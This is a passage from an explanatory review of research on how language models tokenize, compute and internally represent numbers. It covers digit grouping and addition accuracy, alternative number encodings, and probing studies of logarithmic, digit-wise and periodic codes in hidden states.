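Familiarity does not seem to explain why commas help. The models may have seen more numbers written with commas, but a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash worked about as well, and numbers written like 8#302#080 are rare in ordinary text. Separators also add tokens, which give a model more steps of computation, but the extra tokens do not seem to explain the whole gain. When Singh and Strouse placed separators so that they kept the left-hand groups, or added spaces around the plus and equals signs, accuracy stayed below that of right-hand grouping, and the misplaced separators often reduced it.

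In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 with left-hand grouping failed mainly when the answer was longer than both addends. Its accuracy on those problems was 8.25%, whereas it made only 56 errors in the 900 problems where the answer was as long as at least one addend. With right-hand grouping, it made 25 errors in all 1,300 problems. The number of carries made no clear difference, so the difficulty of the sums does not by itself explain the errors on longer answers.

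On these longer answers, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right, and whenever it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the fourth digit was wrong. In 11831536, the fourth digit is the 3 that does not fit into the first token. A model that added the leading tokens and then mishandled the extra digit would make this error, though Singh and Strouse did not determine the mechanism. Most of the other errors, under either grouping, were off by one in the last digit of a token, as would happen if the model missed a carry from the next token.

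These are old models, and the effect varied among them: it was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, later ran a cleaner test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tokens they could set directly. They gave it 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers without separators, and changed only how the digits in the question were grouped. Accuracy rose from 36.5% with digits grouped from the left to 70.2% with digits grouped from the right. The text was identical in both conditions, so neither commas nor familiarity with a written style can explain the gain. Sirovatka and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse's result as their reason for grouping Trinity's digits from the right.

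### Tokens also determine what a model must produce at once

A tokenizer splits the answer as well as the question. A language model produces the answer one token at a time, and training corrects it at each token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that how the answer is split matters more than how the input is split.

Their example is 347 + 231 = 578. A model with a token for 578 has to settle all three digits in one pass through its layers. A model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5, then use it as input while working out the 7, and then the 8. Training minimises a penalty, called the loss, for giving the right token a low probability. The two models minimise

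whole number: −log P(578)
single digits: −log P(5) − log P(7 after 5) − log P(8 after 5 and 7).

Random guessing gets a three-digit answer right once in a thousand attempts under either tokenization. But a model that writes one digit per token gets separate feedback on each digit, while a model that writes the whole number as one token gets the same kind of correction for 579 as for 124.

Commercial models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so Baeumel and colleagues trained their own small, four-layer models on only three-digit addition. They varied whether the model received the addends as whole numbers or as digits and, independently, whether it had to give the answer as a whole number or as digits. They also reversed the digits, so that the example became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then wrote the units first, as people do on paper, and never needed a carry from digits it had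 yet to work out. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions in each condition.

| Addends | Answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the output tokens, because models with the same output tokens behaved alike during training whatever their input tokens. Models that used digits throughout learned quickly from every random starting point, while models that used whole numbers throughout did not learn reliably. The accuracies in the table, which come from the best versions, support the conclusion less well. Whole-number input lowered accuracy about as much as whole-number output, and only the combination lowered it severely.

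The researchers found stronger evidence inside the models. They trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model began to answer. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could read the first digit, but in the last layer they identified the second correctly only 11% or 12% of the time and the third 10% to 18%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In models that wrote the whole number as one token, all three digits became readable by the last layer. The difference depended on the output tokens, not the input tokens. A model that writes digits one at a time therefore seems to compute them one at a time, without first forming the complete answer.

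In normal digit order, the first digit may depend on a carry from later digits, so a model has to look ahead. In this order, probe accuracy for the second digit rose to 29% in models with digit input and 69% in models with whole-number input. For the third digit, it rose to 13% and 56%, respectively. Training still did not reward the models for having these digits early, but predicting the first digit required some of the same information. The gap between 29% and 69% also means that the input tokens affect what a model computes, even when the output tokens are the same.

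The theory does not fully explain the effect of commas. In Baeumel and colleagues' experiment, every number had three digits and fitted into one token, so the digit groups were always aligned. Zheng and colleagues changed how the digits in the question were grouped for an already trained model, and accuracy nearly doubled. The size of the output tokens probably affects how hard addition is to learn, and the alignment of the groups probably affects which sums a trained model gets wrong.

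Some evidence from larger models supports this. An earlier paper from the same group, *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel et al., 2025), compared models that produce a multi-digit number in one pass with models that produce one digit at a time. It reports that the first kind developed separate pathways for hundreds, tens and units, while the second developed only one. The models differed in more than their tokenizers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the output tokens.

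Step-by-step reasoning also changes what a model has to compute in one pass, but Baeumel and colleagues did not include it in their experiment. Kreitner and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. It got 14.2% exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, when it generated an average of 8,749 tokens per problem. They told it not to use a calculator but could not verify that it complied.

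Few researchers take these differences into account. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the tested models tokenized numbers. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference, and the remaining 26 either tested only one type of model or used models with undisclosed tokenizers. When one model beats another at arithmetic in one of those 83 papers, part of the gap may come from the tokenizer, but the survey cannot show how much.

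### Can a model receive the value itself?

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by giving the model a number's value directly. *xVal* (2023) uses a single token for all numbers and multiplies that token's embedding by the number. The result varies smoothly with magnitude, but numbers have to be scaled to fit between −5 and 5. If 5 stands for a million, then 570 becomes 0.00285 and 580 becomes 0.0029, which a network can easily confuse.

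Another design, FoNE, represents a number by its position on a set of dials. A dial with a period of ten records 7 as seven tenths of a turn and 5 as half a turn. Adding the turns gives 1.2, which leaves the dial at 0.2, the position for the last digit of 12. In symbols, if F(x) is the position of x on a dial with period T, written as a complex number, then

F(x) = e^(2πix/T), and F(x + y) = F(x) · F(y).

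A model can therefore add two numbers without handling carries, but multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that any correct method of multiplying must in effect recover the digits from the dials, multiply them, and convert the result back.

BitTokens gives the model one token per number, containing the 64 binary digits that computers use to store the number and the 64 for its reciprocal. Its designers trained small models with 117 million parameters on several tasks at once and counted the answers that were exactly correct.

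| Number input | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

BitTokens still represents numbers in a notation, binary, in which neighbours such as 7 and 8 (0111 and 1000) can differ in every digit. When Kreitner and colleagues replaced the binary digits inside the single token with decimal ones, the multiplication score, which is roughly the share of leading digits the model gets right, fell from 0.99 to 0.53. The method's success evidently depended heavily on the choice of notation inside the token, and not only on putting the whole number into one token.

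Encoding a number as a single token also gives the model only one pass to produce the answer. In models trained only to calculate the mean of a list, BitTokens scored 0.53 on the same scale, against 0.97 for single-digit tokens. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that models with several tokens per number can refine the answer as they write it. BitTokens also does not recognise scientific notation as one number, so 580 and 5.8 × 10² still reach the model in different forms.

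*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) keeps a number's ordinary digits and puts an extra token in front of them. A small network computes this token's vector, f(x), from the number x. When the model writes a number, x is not yet known, so another small network predicts f(x) from the model's current hidden state. Training brings this prediction close to the true f(x) and also includes writing numbers from the prediction alone.

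Dutulescu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, with at most seven digits. A standard model got 68.7% of answers exactly right, and the better of two versions of the design got 72.4%. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 64.6% on division with a fraction as the answer and from 24.5% to 36.7% on multiplication, but only from 66.0% to 68.2% on addition. Accuracy at choosing the larger of two numbers stayed at 99.4%, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether explicit values help with comparison.

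The source of the gain is uncertain. A rival method, which has the model state the number of digits in the answer before giving it, reached 54.5% on multiplication, well above the value-aware model, although it did worse overall. This method supplies only the length of a numeral, not a value. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test an extra token without a value, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional computation. The better version of their small network reads x one decimal digit at a time, so its "value" also comes from a notation.

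Newer proposals combine several kinds of information about a number. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an input that adds together a set of dials, the logarithm of the number's size, and its sign. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes labeling each group of three digits with its place value, so that 1234567 becomes 1m, 234k and 567. Chetverina has not yet tested the idea.

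### Could a model misread the tokens and still use an abstract code?

Even if a model uses an abstract code for quantities, tokenization could affect its accuracy by causing it to misread numbers. The model might convert the tokens 830, 208 and 0 into the wrong quantity and then do the addition correctly.

Misreading the addends does not explain GPT-3.5's errors. The tokenizer splits seven-digit addends the same way whether their sum has seven digits or eight, so a model that misread them should fail on both kinds of problem, but GPT-3.5 failed mainly when the sum had eight digits. It had no general trouble writing longer answers, since the 900 problems on which it did well included sums of a seven-digit and an eight-digit number with eight-digit answers. Its accuracy collapsed only when the grouping of the answer's digits matched neither addend's. A system that converted both addends into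 quantities, added them and wrote out the result should not fail on those problems in particular.

Singh and Strouse also had GPT-3.5 repeat each problem with commas before solving it. The model then did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas themselves, so it could read digits grouped from the left accurately enough to copy them. Accuracy did not recover as much when the model used commas only in its answer. Singh and Strouse conclude that models can convert between the groupings in writing but do not do so internally. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5's exact addition of long numbers depends on how the numbers are tokenized.

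GPT-3.5's errors are compatible with a common code for magnitude. An answer with the right length and the right first three digits is always within 1% of the true sum, so the model may have estimated the total well and used a separate, token-based procedure for the exact digits, as in the mixed design. But adding the leading tokens would give an equally good estimate, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which method the model used.

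Models can also recover the same meaning from very different tokens, at least for words. When Zheng and colleagues split ordinary text into single characters, a form the models had not seen in training, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could repeat 92% of words split in unusual ways, but did little better than chance at telling these correctly spelled words from real misspellings. It seems to have recovered the words while still treating the odd splits as errors in the text. A model could similarly represent the same magnitude for a number however it is split, while keeping traces of the original tokens.

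Baeumel and colleagues probed for the digits of the answer, not the size of the addends. A model adding 347 and 231 may therefore still have both magnitudes in its hidden states when it has worked out only the first digit of 578.

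## What do a model's internal states record about a number?

Researchers disagree about how models represent numbers in their hidden states, even numbers written in ordinary digits. Four findings reported between 2024 and 2026 seem to conflict. A linear probe can read a number's value from these states. Models space numbers logarithmically, with large numbers closer together than small ones. Each decimal digit has its own circular code. Models from different families represent numbers as the same set of repeating waves. Value and logarithmic spacing concern magnitude, which an abstract code for quantities might well record. The digit circles and waves seem tied to the decimal system, as they might be if the model were still working on notation.

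### The number 347 in four codes

A linear code places each number n on a line at a position proportional to n. The nearest neighbours of 347 are then 346 and 348, and 347 and 357 are as far apart as 47 and 57.

A logarithmic code keeps the same order but places n at log n. The distance between two numbers then depends on their ratio, because log b − log a = log(b/a). On this scale, 47 and 57 are almost seven times as far apart as 347 and 357.

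In a digit-wise code, each digit d has a place on a circle, like an hour on a clock with ten hours:

d → (cos 2πd/10, sin 2πd/10).

The number 347 is represented on three such circles, one for each digit, at three tenths, four tenths and seven tenths of a turn. One step is the same distance on every circle, so 346, 348, 337, 357, 247 and 447 are equally close to 347. Since each circle closes, 9 is next to 0.

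A periodic code applies the same formula to the whole number, as the dials in FoNE do. A wave of period T places n at

n → (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T).

A wave with period T records only n modulo T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For periods of 2, 5 and 10, the remainders of 347 are 1, 2 and 7. The numbers 7, 357 and 947 have the same remainders.

A wave of period 10 is the same as the circle for the units digit, but longer waves differ from the other digit circles. The tens circle stays at 4 from 340 to 349 and then jumps to 5, while a wave of period 100 advances a hundredth of a turn with each number. A wave of period 1,000 turns only once between 0 and 999, so it works as a rough scale of size.

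The table gives the distance from 347 to four other numbers in each code, with all circles and waves equally large. Only distances in the same row are comparable.

| Code | 348 | 350 | 357 | 447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic (base 10) | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| Digit circles | 0.62 | 1.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 | 2.40 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 |

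The pair 999 and 1000 is a poor test for digit circles, although it can identify a system that stores digits as unrelated symbols. Written as 0999 and 1000, the two numbers differ by one step on each of four circles, so the distance between them is 1.24. The distance between 999 and 994 is larger, at 2. Pairs such as 347 and 350 are more informative, because digit circles place them far apart although they are close in value.

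### Reading the value with a linear probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave 9,000 addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral 7B. They trained a linear probe at every layer to read the addends and the model's answer. The probes reached a high R² at all layers, but at every layer fewer than half of the readings were within 1% of the true number. For 347, that margin runs from 344 to 350, so even a reading within it would often be too imprecise for exact addition. Small neural networks used as probes did no better than the linear ones.

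Probes can achieve a high R² over such a wide range just by detecting how many digits a number has. In the earliest layer of the smaller LLaMA-2 model, the probes did little more than that. To check the other layers, Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers with as many digits as the addends. These did consistently worse than the original probes, so the hidden states contain information about a number's size beyond its digit count.

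To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers gave Mistral the problem 5678 + 1234 and patched in hidden states from a run with 9999 in place of 5678. Mistral processes numbers one digit at a time, and a probe can recover the whole value of 9999 from the state at its last digit. If the model adds with that value, copying this state to the last digit of 5678 should change the answer from 6912 to 11233, the sum of 9999 and 1234. The answer rose only to 6913, as if 5678 had become 5679. Copying the state at the first digit gave 10912, the answer for 9678 + 1234. At each position, patching replaced only the digit there. The state at the last digit encoded the number's whole value, but the model evidently used the separate digits to add.

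When Zhu and colleagues shifted the states in six middle layers in the direction that their probe associated with larger answers, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger number counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. The intervention shows that a direction for size can influence the output, but not that the model uses it to determine exact answers.

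### Is the spacing linear or logarithmic?

In the title of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, "linearly" refers to how the probe decodes the hidden state, not to how the model spaces numbers. All their probes predicted the logarithm of a number, because probes for the raw values could give erroneous results over such a wide range. Yuchi and colleagues use the same target for their probes across notations. These probes cannot determine how the model spaces numbers, because training selects whichever combination of hidden-state values best fits the target.

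AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most without any information about the numbers' values. They gave six models numbers from clusters around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1020, and measured the gaps between the clusters along that direction. They then fitted

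gap i ≈ α · βⁱ.

β is 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times the one before, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. It ranged from 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B to 1.33 in Llama 3.2 1B, and was 1.05 in Mistral 7B, so every model was much closer to logarithmic than to linear. A supervised method stretched the scale because it was trained to predict the raw values, which are a linear target. With that method, β rose in every model and reached about 15 in Mistral, although with a wide margin of error.

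The PCA results are less uniform than the values of β suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main direction barely kept the numbers in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.93 or more in the other models. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters of matching lengths. One direction accounted for much less of the variation in letters than in numbers. But in Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings still lined up by length, with correlations of 0.89 and values of β of 0.53 and 0.60. Letter strings have no magnitude, so in these two models length alone can produce a compressed line. Numbers clustered around powers of ten differ mainly in length, so they are a poor choice for testing whether the line reflects magnitude or length.

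*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, March 2026) provides better evidence. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in ordinary sentences and measured the distances between the hidden states for all 325 pairs. In the best-fitting layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves accounted for 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in every layer of the upper half of both Llama and Mistral 7B. It also fitted better in Qwen 2.5 7B, though the fit was weaker.

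Cacioli suggests that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible because a logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short stretch. For a small step δ,

log(n + δ) ≈ log n + δ/n,

so a linear probe could succeed on numbers close to 347. This is true, but it does not explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers ran from 10 to nearly 10 billion. Cacioli also describes them as having found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, although they used logarithmic targets throughout. The reconciliation is right for a simpler reason, which is that a linear probe for log x and a logarithmic number line describe the same thing.

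The model's answers depended most on layers other than those with the clearest logarithmic spacing. Cacioli asked Llama to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" while shifting its hidden states along the direction for magnitude. In an early layer, this changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as shifting them in random directions. In a late layer where the spacing was most nearly logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. Late layers could use magnitude in a way that shifting along one direction doesn't detect.

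### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the errors that models make. The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833. If a model added noisy magnitudes, its wrong answers should be close to 833, such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva found that answers like 633 or 823 are more likely.

In a test of 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so it was not writing these answers digit by digit. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when it added 15 numbers.

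Mistakes in carrying could also explain these errors, since they too change an answer by a multiple of 10 or 100. A model could therefore hold the magnitude of each addend and still make such errors by adding column by column. Levy and Geva also ran a test without carrying, in which they asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A system that compared magnitudes should have done best with the hundreds, where the numbers are furthest apart.

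The researchers then looked for the digits in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit position, they trained a probe to map the hidden state to a point on a circle, and converted the angle of that point back into a digit:

digit = (10 / 2π) × angle.

The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers up to about 2,000 and tested on 200 others. From layer 3 upwards, they got every digit right for an average of 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, they made no errors. Probes for digits in bases other than 10 rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, although base 5 did better than the rest, which might be expected because 5 is a factor of 10. A probe that placed the whole value on a single large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

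In the circular code, flipping the sign of both coordinates moves a point half a turn, which adds 5 to the digit. Doing this to the tens digit of 347 should therefore produce 397. Levy and Geva tested this on Llama with prompts such as "347 + 0 =", changing one digit in an early layer. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close in about half of the cases. An intervention based on a linear code for magnitude produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

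The digit circles therefore influence the model's output, but most interventions did not produce the exact target, even with the reversed signal amplified 19-fold. The researchers suggest that the model may hold a number in several redundant forms, or that some information had already moved on before layer 3.

Levy and Geva point out that representing each digit separately makes a number more resistant to noise, which may explain why a model does this even when it reads 347 as one token. If the model stored 120 as a single magnitude, a 1% error would turn it into about 121, which is wrong. The same error in a digit's position on its circle is too small to change the digit, so the model can still recover 120 exactly.

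### Waves shared across model families

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested a more general periodic code. Their probe gives every candidate number r from 0 to 999 a score and selects the highest:

score(r) = Σⱼ zⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼ r + φⱼ).

Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state, and training sets the height aⱼ, frequency fⱼ and starting point φⱼ of each wave. The probe can only succeed on new numbers if waves connect them to the numbers it was trained on. But the frequencies need not correspond to base 10, and the probe may also use low-frequency waves that record approximate size.

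The researchers applied the probe to six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using sentences on topics including times, measurements, medicine and cooking. On numbers it had not seen in training, the probe usually identified the exact value more than 90% of the time, except in the first and last layers. Linear probes did worse. Together with the digit circles, these results explain why Zhu and colleagues found only approximate values. The hidden states contain the exact number, but a linear readout of its logarithm recovers it only approximately.

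The waves were also very similar across models. Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of numbers, the lists of values that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, in eight models. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, which makes the result look slightly tidier than it is, but the frequencies for random word fragments agreed much less. The code was also stable across layers within a model. A probe trained on all layers but one could read numbers from the remaining layer almost perfectly, again except at the beginning and end.

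For numbers longer than one token, the final token's hidden state also encoded the earlier tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, which groups digits in threes, the probe recovered the preceding group from that state with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the probe could barely recover the group five places back.

Interventions suggest that the waves help determine the answer. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues moved its hidden state towards the pattern that their probe associated with the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. A model could not correct itself this way, because the researchers supplied the correct answer and chose the size of change that worked best in each layer. The experiment shows that later layers can turn a wave pattern into the number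 it stands for, but not whether models also use waves to carry out addition.

### When do periodic features become usable?

Repeating patterns in a model's internal states need not be useful to the model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older programs such as fastText. They also found them without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. The count has peaks at regular intervals because people write round numbers more often than others.

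The researchers measured a wave's strength with a Fourier transform. If e(n) is the embedding of n, and N is how many numbers there are, the strength at period T is the squared length of

F = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πin/T).

To test whether the pattern is usable, they trained a linear probe to predict n modulo T from the embedding. They scored it as

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. They proved that a usable pattern requires a wave, but that a strong wave can exist without a usable pattern.

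The construction behind their proof uses embeddings with a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 347 is at 36.02, 357 at 36.05 and 348 at 41.02. All numbers ending in 7 form one tight group, and a linear probe can identify them. With B = 50 instead, 347 is at 1735, 348 at 1740 and 357 at 1785. The numbers are in order of size, so the ten final digits are interleaved. No linear probe can then identify the last digit of numbers up to 999 more than about 11% of the time. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on A.

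Whether real models learn usable patterns depends on their training data. Fu and colleagues trained small models, with about 300 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of web text altered in different ways. The waves were almost identical in every condition, but the scores for n modulo 10 differed widely.

| Training text | Score for n modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85% |
| The model never sees two numbers together | 45% |
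| The model sees only one preceding token | 41% |
| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | 29% |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

The frequencies of numbers are enough to produce waves. To learn which numbers share a last digit, a model also needs training text in which the numbers appear next to the right words and alongside other numbers. The network's design matters too. An LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text developed stronger waves than the standard design, but its score stayed near 0%.

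The tokenizer becomes decisive when a model learns only from addition problems. Fu and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to nine digits, split into groups of three. Each token c of the answer then follows from the tokens a and b above it:

c = (a + b + carry) modulo 1,000.

The model has to learn how sums wrap around at 1,000, and patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 help because these numbers divide 1,000. These models scored almost 100% for all three periods. When every addend and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the scores stayed near 0%. Scores also stayed near 0% for six-digit addition when most numbers had their own token. This doesn't contradict the results for Llama 3, which also has one token per number up to 999, because Llama can learn the pattern from ordinary text.

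The base of the numeral system also affects which periods a model learns. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned usable patterns with periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Models trained in base 16 learned no usable patterns. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the factors of each base. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

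### How much of the representation is magnitude?

Cacioli took the digit-wise findings as a challenge to logarithmic spacing and estimated how much magnitude and digit structure each contribute. Differences in log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between numbers, and differences in the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This suggests that digit structure is secondary to magnitude.

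However, the estimate does not test Levy and Geva's claim. The number of digits is the same for 347, 350 and 999, while the code they describe depends on which digits a number contains. The choice of numbers also favoured magnitude. Of the 26 numbers, 16 were multiples of ten, and waves of period 2, 5 and 10 place all of these at the same point. Such waves could be strong in the model and still add nothing to the distances among those 16 numbers. Cacioli planned to run a separate test for periodic patterns only if the other codes fitted poorly. They did not, so Cacioli never ran it.

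The balance between magnitude and digit count also depends on the range. In a second study, Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared the logarithmic scale with a version that adds a fixed distance whenever two numbers have different numbers of digits:

distance = |log a − log b| + 1 if the digit counts differ.

The added version fitted better in six models, at every layer in the main analysis. For numbers from 4 to 20, the best correlation for Llama 3 8B rose only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. For numbers from 70 to 130, it rose from 0.44 to 0.68. A similar boundary at 150, where the number of digits does not change, made almost no difference. Over the shorter range from 70 to 130, whether a number has two digits or three matters much more than the estimate of 8% to 15% suggests. Llama reads both 99 and 100 as single tokens, so the number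 of tokens cannot be the cause.

Magnitude and periodic codes need not compete, because a hidden state contains thousands of values and can hold both. A simple combination is a helix, which rises steadily with n while going round a circle:

n → (n, cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T).

The height gives the approximate size, and the position on the circle gives the remainder. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* similarly combines a logarithm with waves whose periods range from a thousandth to a trillion.

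Trained models seem to arrive at similar shapes. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B as they solved two-digit additions and multiplications. They compared a line, a circle, a helix and several other shapes as descriptions of the hidden state just before the answer. Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, which combines two circles.

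A shape that a probe finds for one property of a number may come from something else the model has calculated. For example, a circle in the hidden states may look like a code for the last digit but reflect a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the units digits is 3 × 7 = 21, which determines that the answer ends in 1, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed related quantities from the hidden states and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, and they classified the shape as inherited from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed all their tests, which required that a property be readable, have a clear shape of its own and affect the output. Inherited shapes influenced the output about as often as the others.

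### Are base-10 features notation or quantity?

The number 347 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10, whether someone writes it as 347, as CCCXLVII or, in base 16, as 15B. A wave of period 10 therefore records a fact about the quantity. The remainder of 5 from dividing 347 by 9 is just as much a fact about the quantity, and only people who count in tens have a reason to care more about the remainder from dividing by 10.

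Most models show this bias. Fu and colleagues tested the embeddings of eight trained models and found almost perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For 7, Llama 3 8B did no better than chance, and for 9 it scored 10%. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model at 671 billion parameters, scored 84% for 7 and 92% for 9. No single decimal digit determines the remainder after division by 7 or 9, so DeepSeek-V3 records more about a number than its last digit. It could still have learned these remainders from patterns in the digits, since the remainder after division by 9, for example, follows from their sum.

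The digit circles also mean different things in different models. In Mistral, the 7 in 347 is a separate token, so the circle for the units digit may be little more than a copy of the written character. In Llama 3, 347 is a single token that doesn't show its digits, so the model must have learned from the contexts in which the token occurs that 347 has something in common with 7 and 357.

An abstract code can have a decimal format. The one McCloskey proposed keeps the tens structure of decimal notation, but people would reach it from words as well as from digits. By the same standard, digit circles would be an abstract code if "three hundred and forty-seven" set them to the same positions as 347. They would then represent the quantity, though not as a magnitude, in a format the model had taken from decimal notation.

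Experiments that use only decimal numerals cannot show whether a model records a number's last digit or its remainder after division by 10, because in decimal the two are always the same. In base 16 they can differ. For example, 347 is written 15B, which ends in B, but its remainder is still 7.

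## Do two notations for the same number share one internal representation?

A model could represent 580 and 5.8 × 10² equally well but in different ways. Researchers test for a shared representation by measuring how well results from probes and individual neurons carry over from one notation to another. Yuchi and colleagues compare ordinary digits with scientific notation in the most detailed study, and several other groups compare digits with number words. The results suggest that different notations share part of their internal representation.

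### One probe for two notations

Yuchi and colleagues wrote 11,200 questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", each with one number in scientific notation and one in ordinary digits. The questions were split evenly among numbers of two to nine digits. The researchers ran the questions through seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral 7B, one probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998 on new questions, with a median error of about 2.3%.

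Length alone accounts for most of this R². If the numbers cover each length evenly, a probe given only a number's digit count or exponent would reach an R² of about 0.99. However, its median error would be nearly 60%, so the hidden states clearly encode much more than length.

Yuchi and colleagues report the most important result on sharing in a footnote. When they applied the Mistral probe trained only on ordinary digits to scientific notation, R² fell to 0.56. When they applied the probe trained only on scientific notation to ordinary digits, it fell to 0.34. For numbers in this range, those scores imply that the probes were typically off by factors of at least 30 and 70, so they often got even the number of digits wrong. The transfer partly worked, since the probes' readings still rose with the true values, with correlations of at least 0.75 and 0.58.

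Some of the failure may come from the choice of layer. Yuchi and colleagues selected the layer where each probe worked best on its own notation, and for scientific notation that was near the top of the network. A probe from a layer that suits one notation may do badly on the other because, at that layer, the model is still processing the other numeral or has already gone on to later computations. Transfer scores for every layer would help settle this.

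A probe trained on both notations did worse on real text, with an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19% on numerals from scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many different roles in papers and that the model may store them differently depending on the role. They also warn that the much better score on their own questions depends on the fixed wording.

### Why a joint probe can succeed without a shared code

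A hidden state with two values, as in the earlier example, could be (x, 0) for digits and (0, x) for number words, where x is the logarithm of the number. A probe with weights (1, 1) would give x for both.

On digits alone, the second value is always zero, so the data do not determine its weight. Yuchi and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights by minimising

Σ (x − w · h − b)² + λ|w|²,

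where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the unneeded weight to zero, which is why the probe fails on words.

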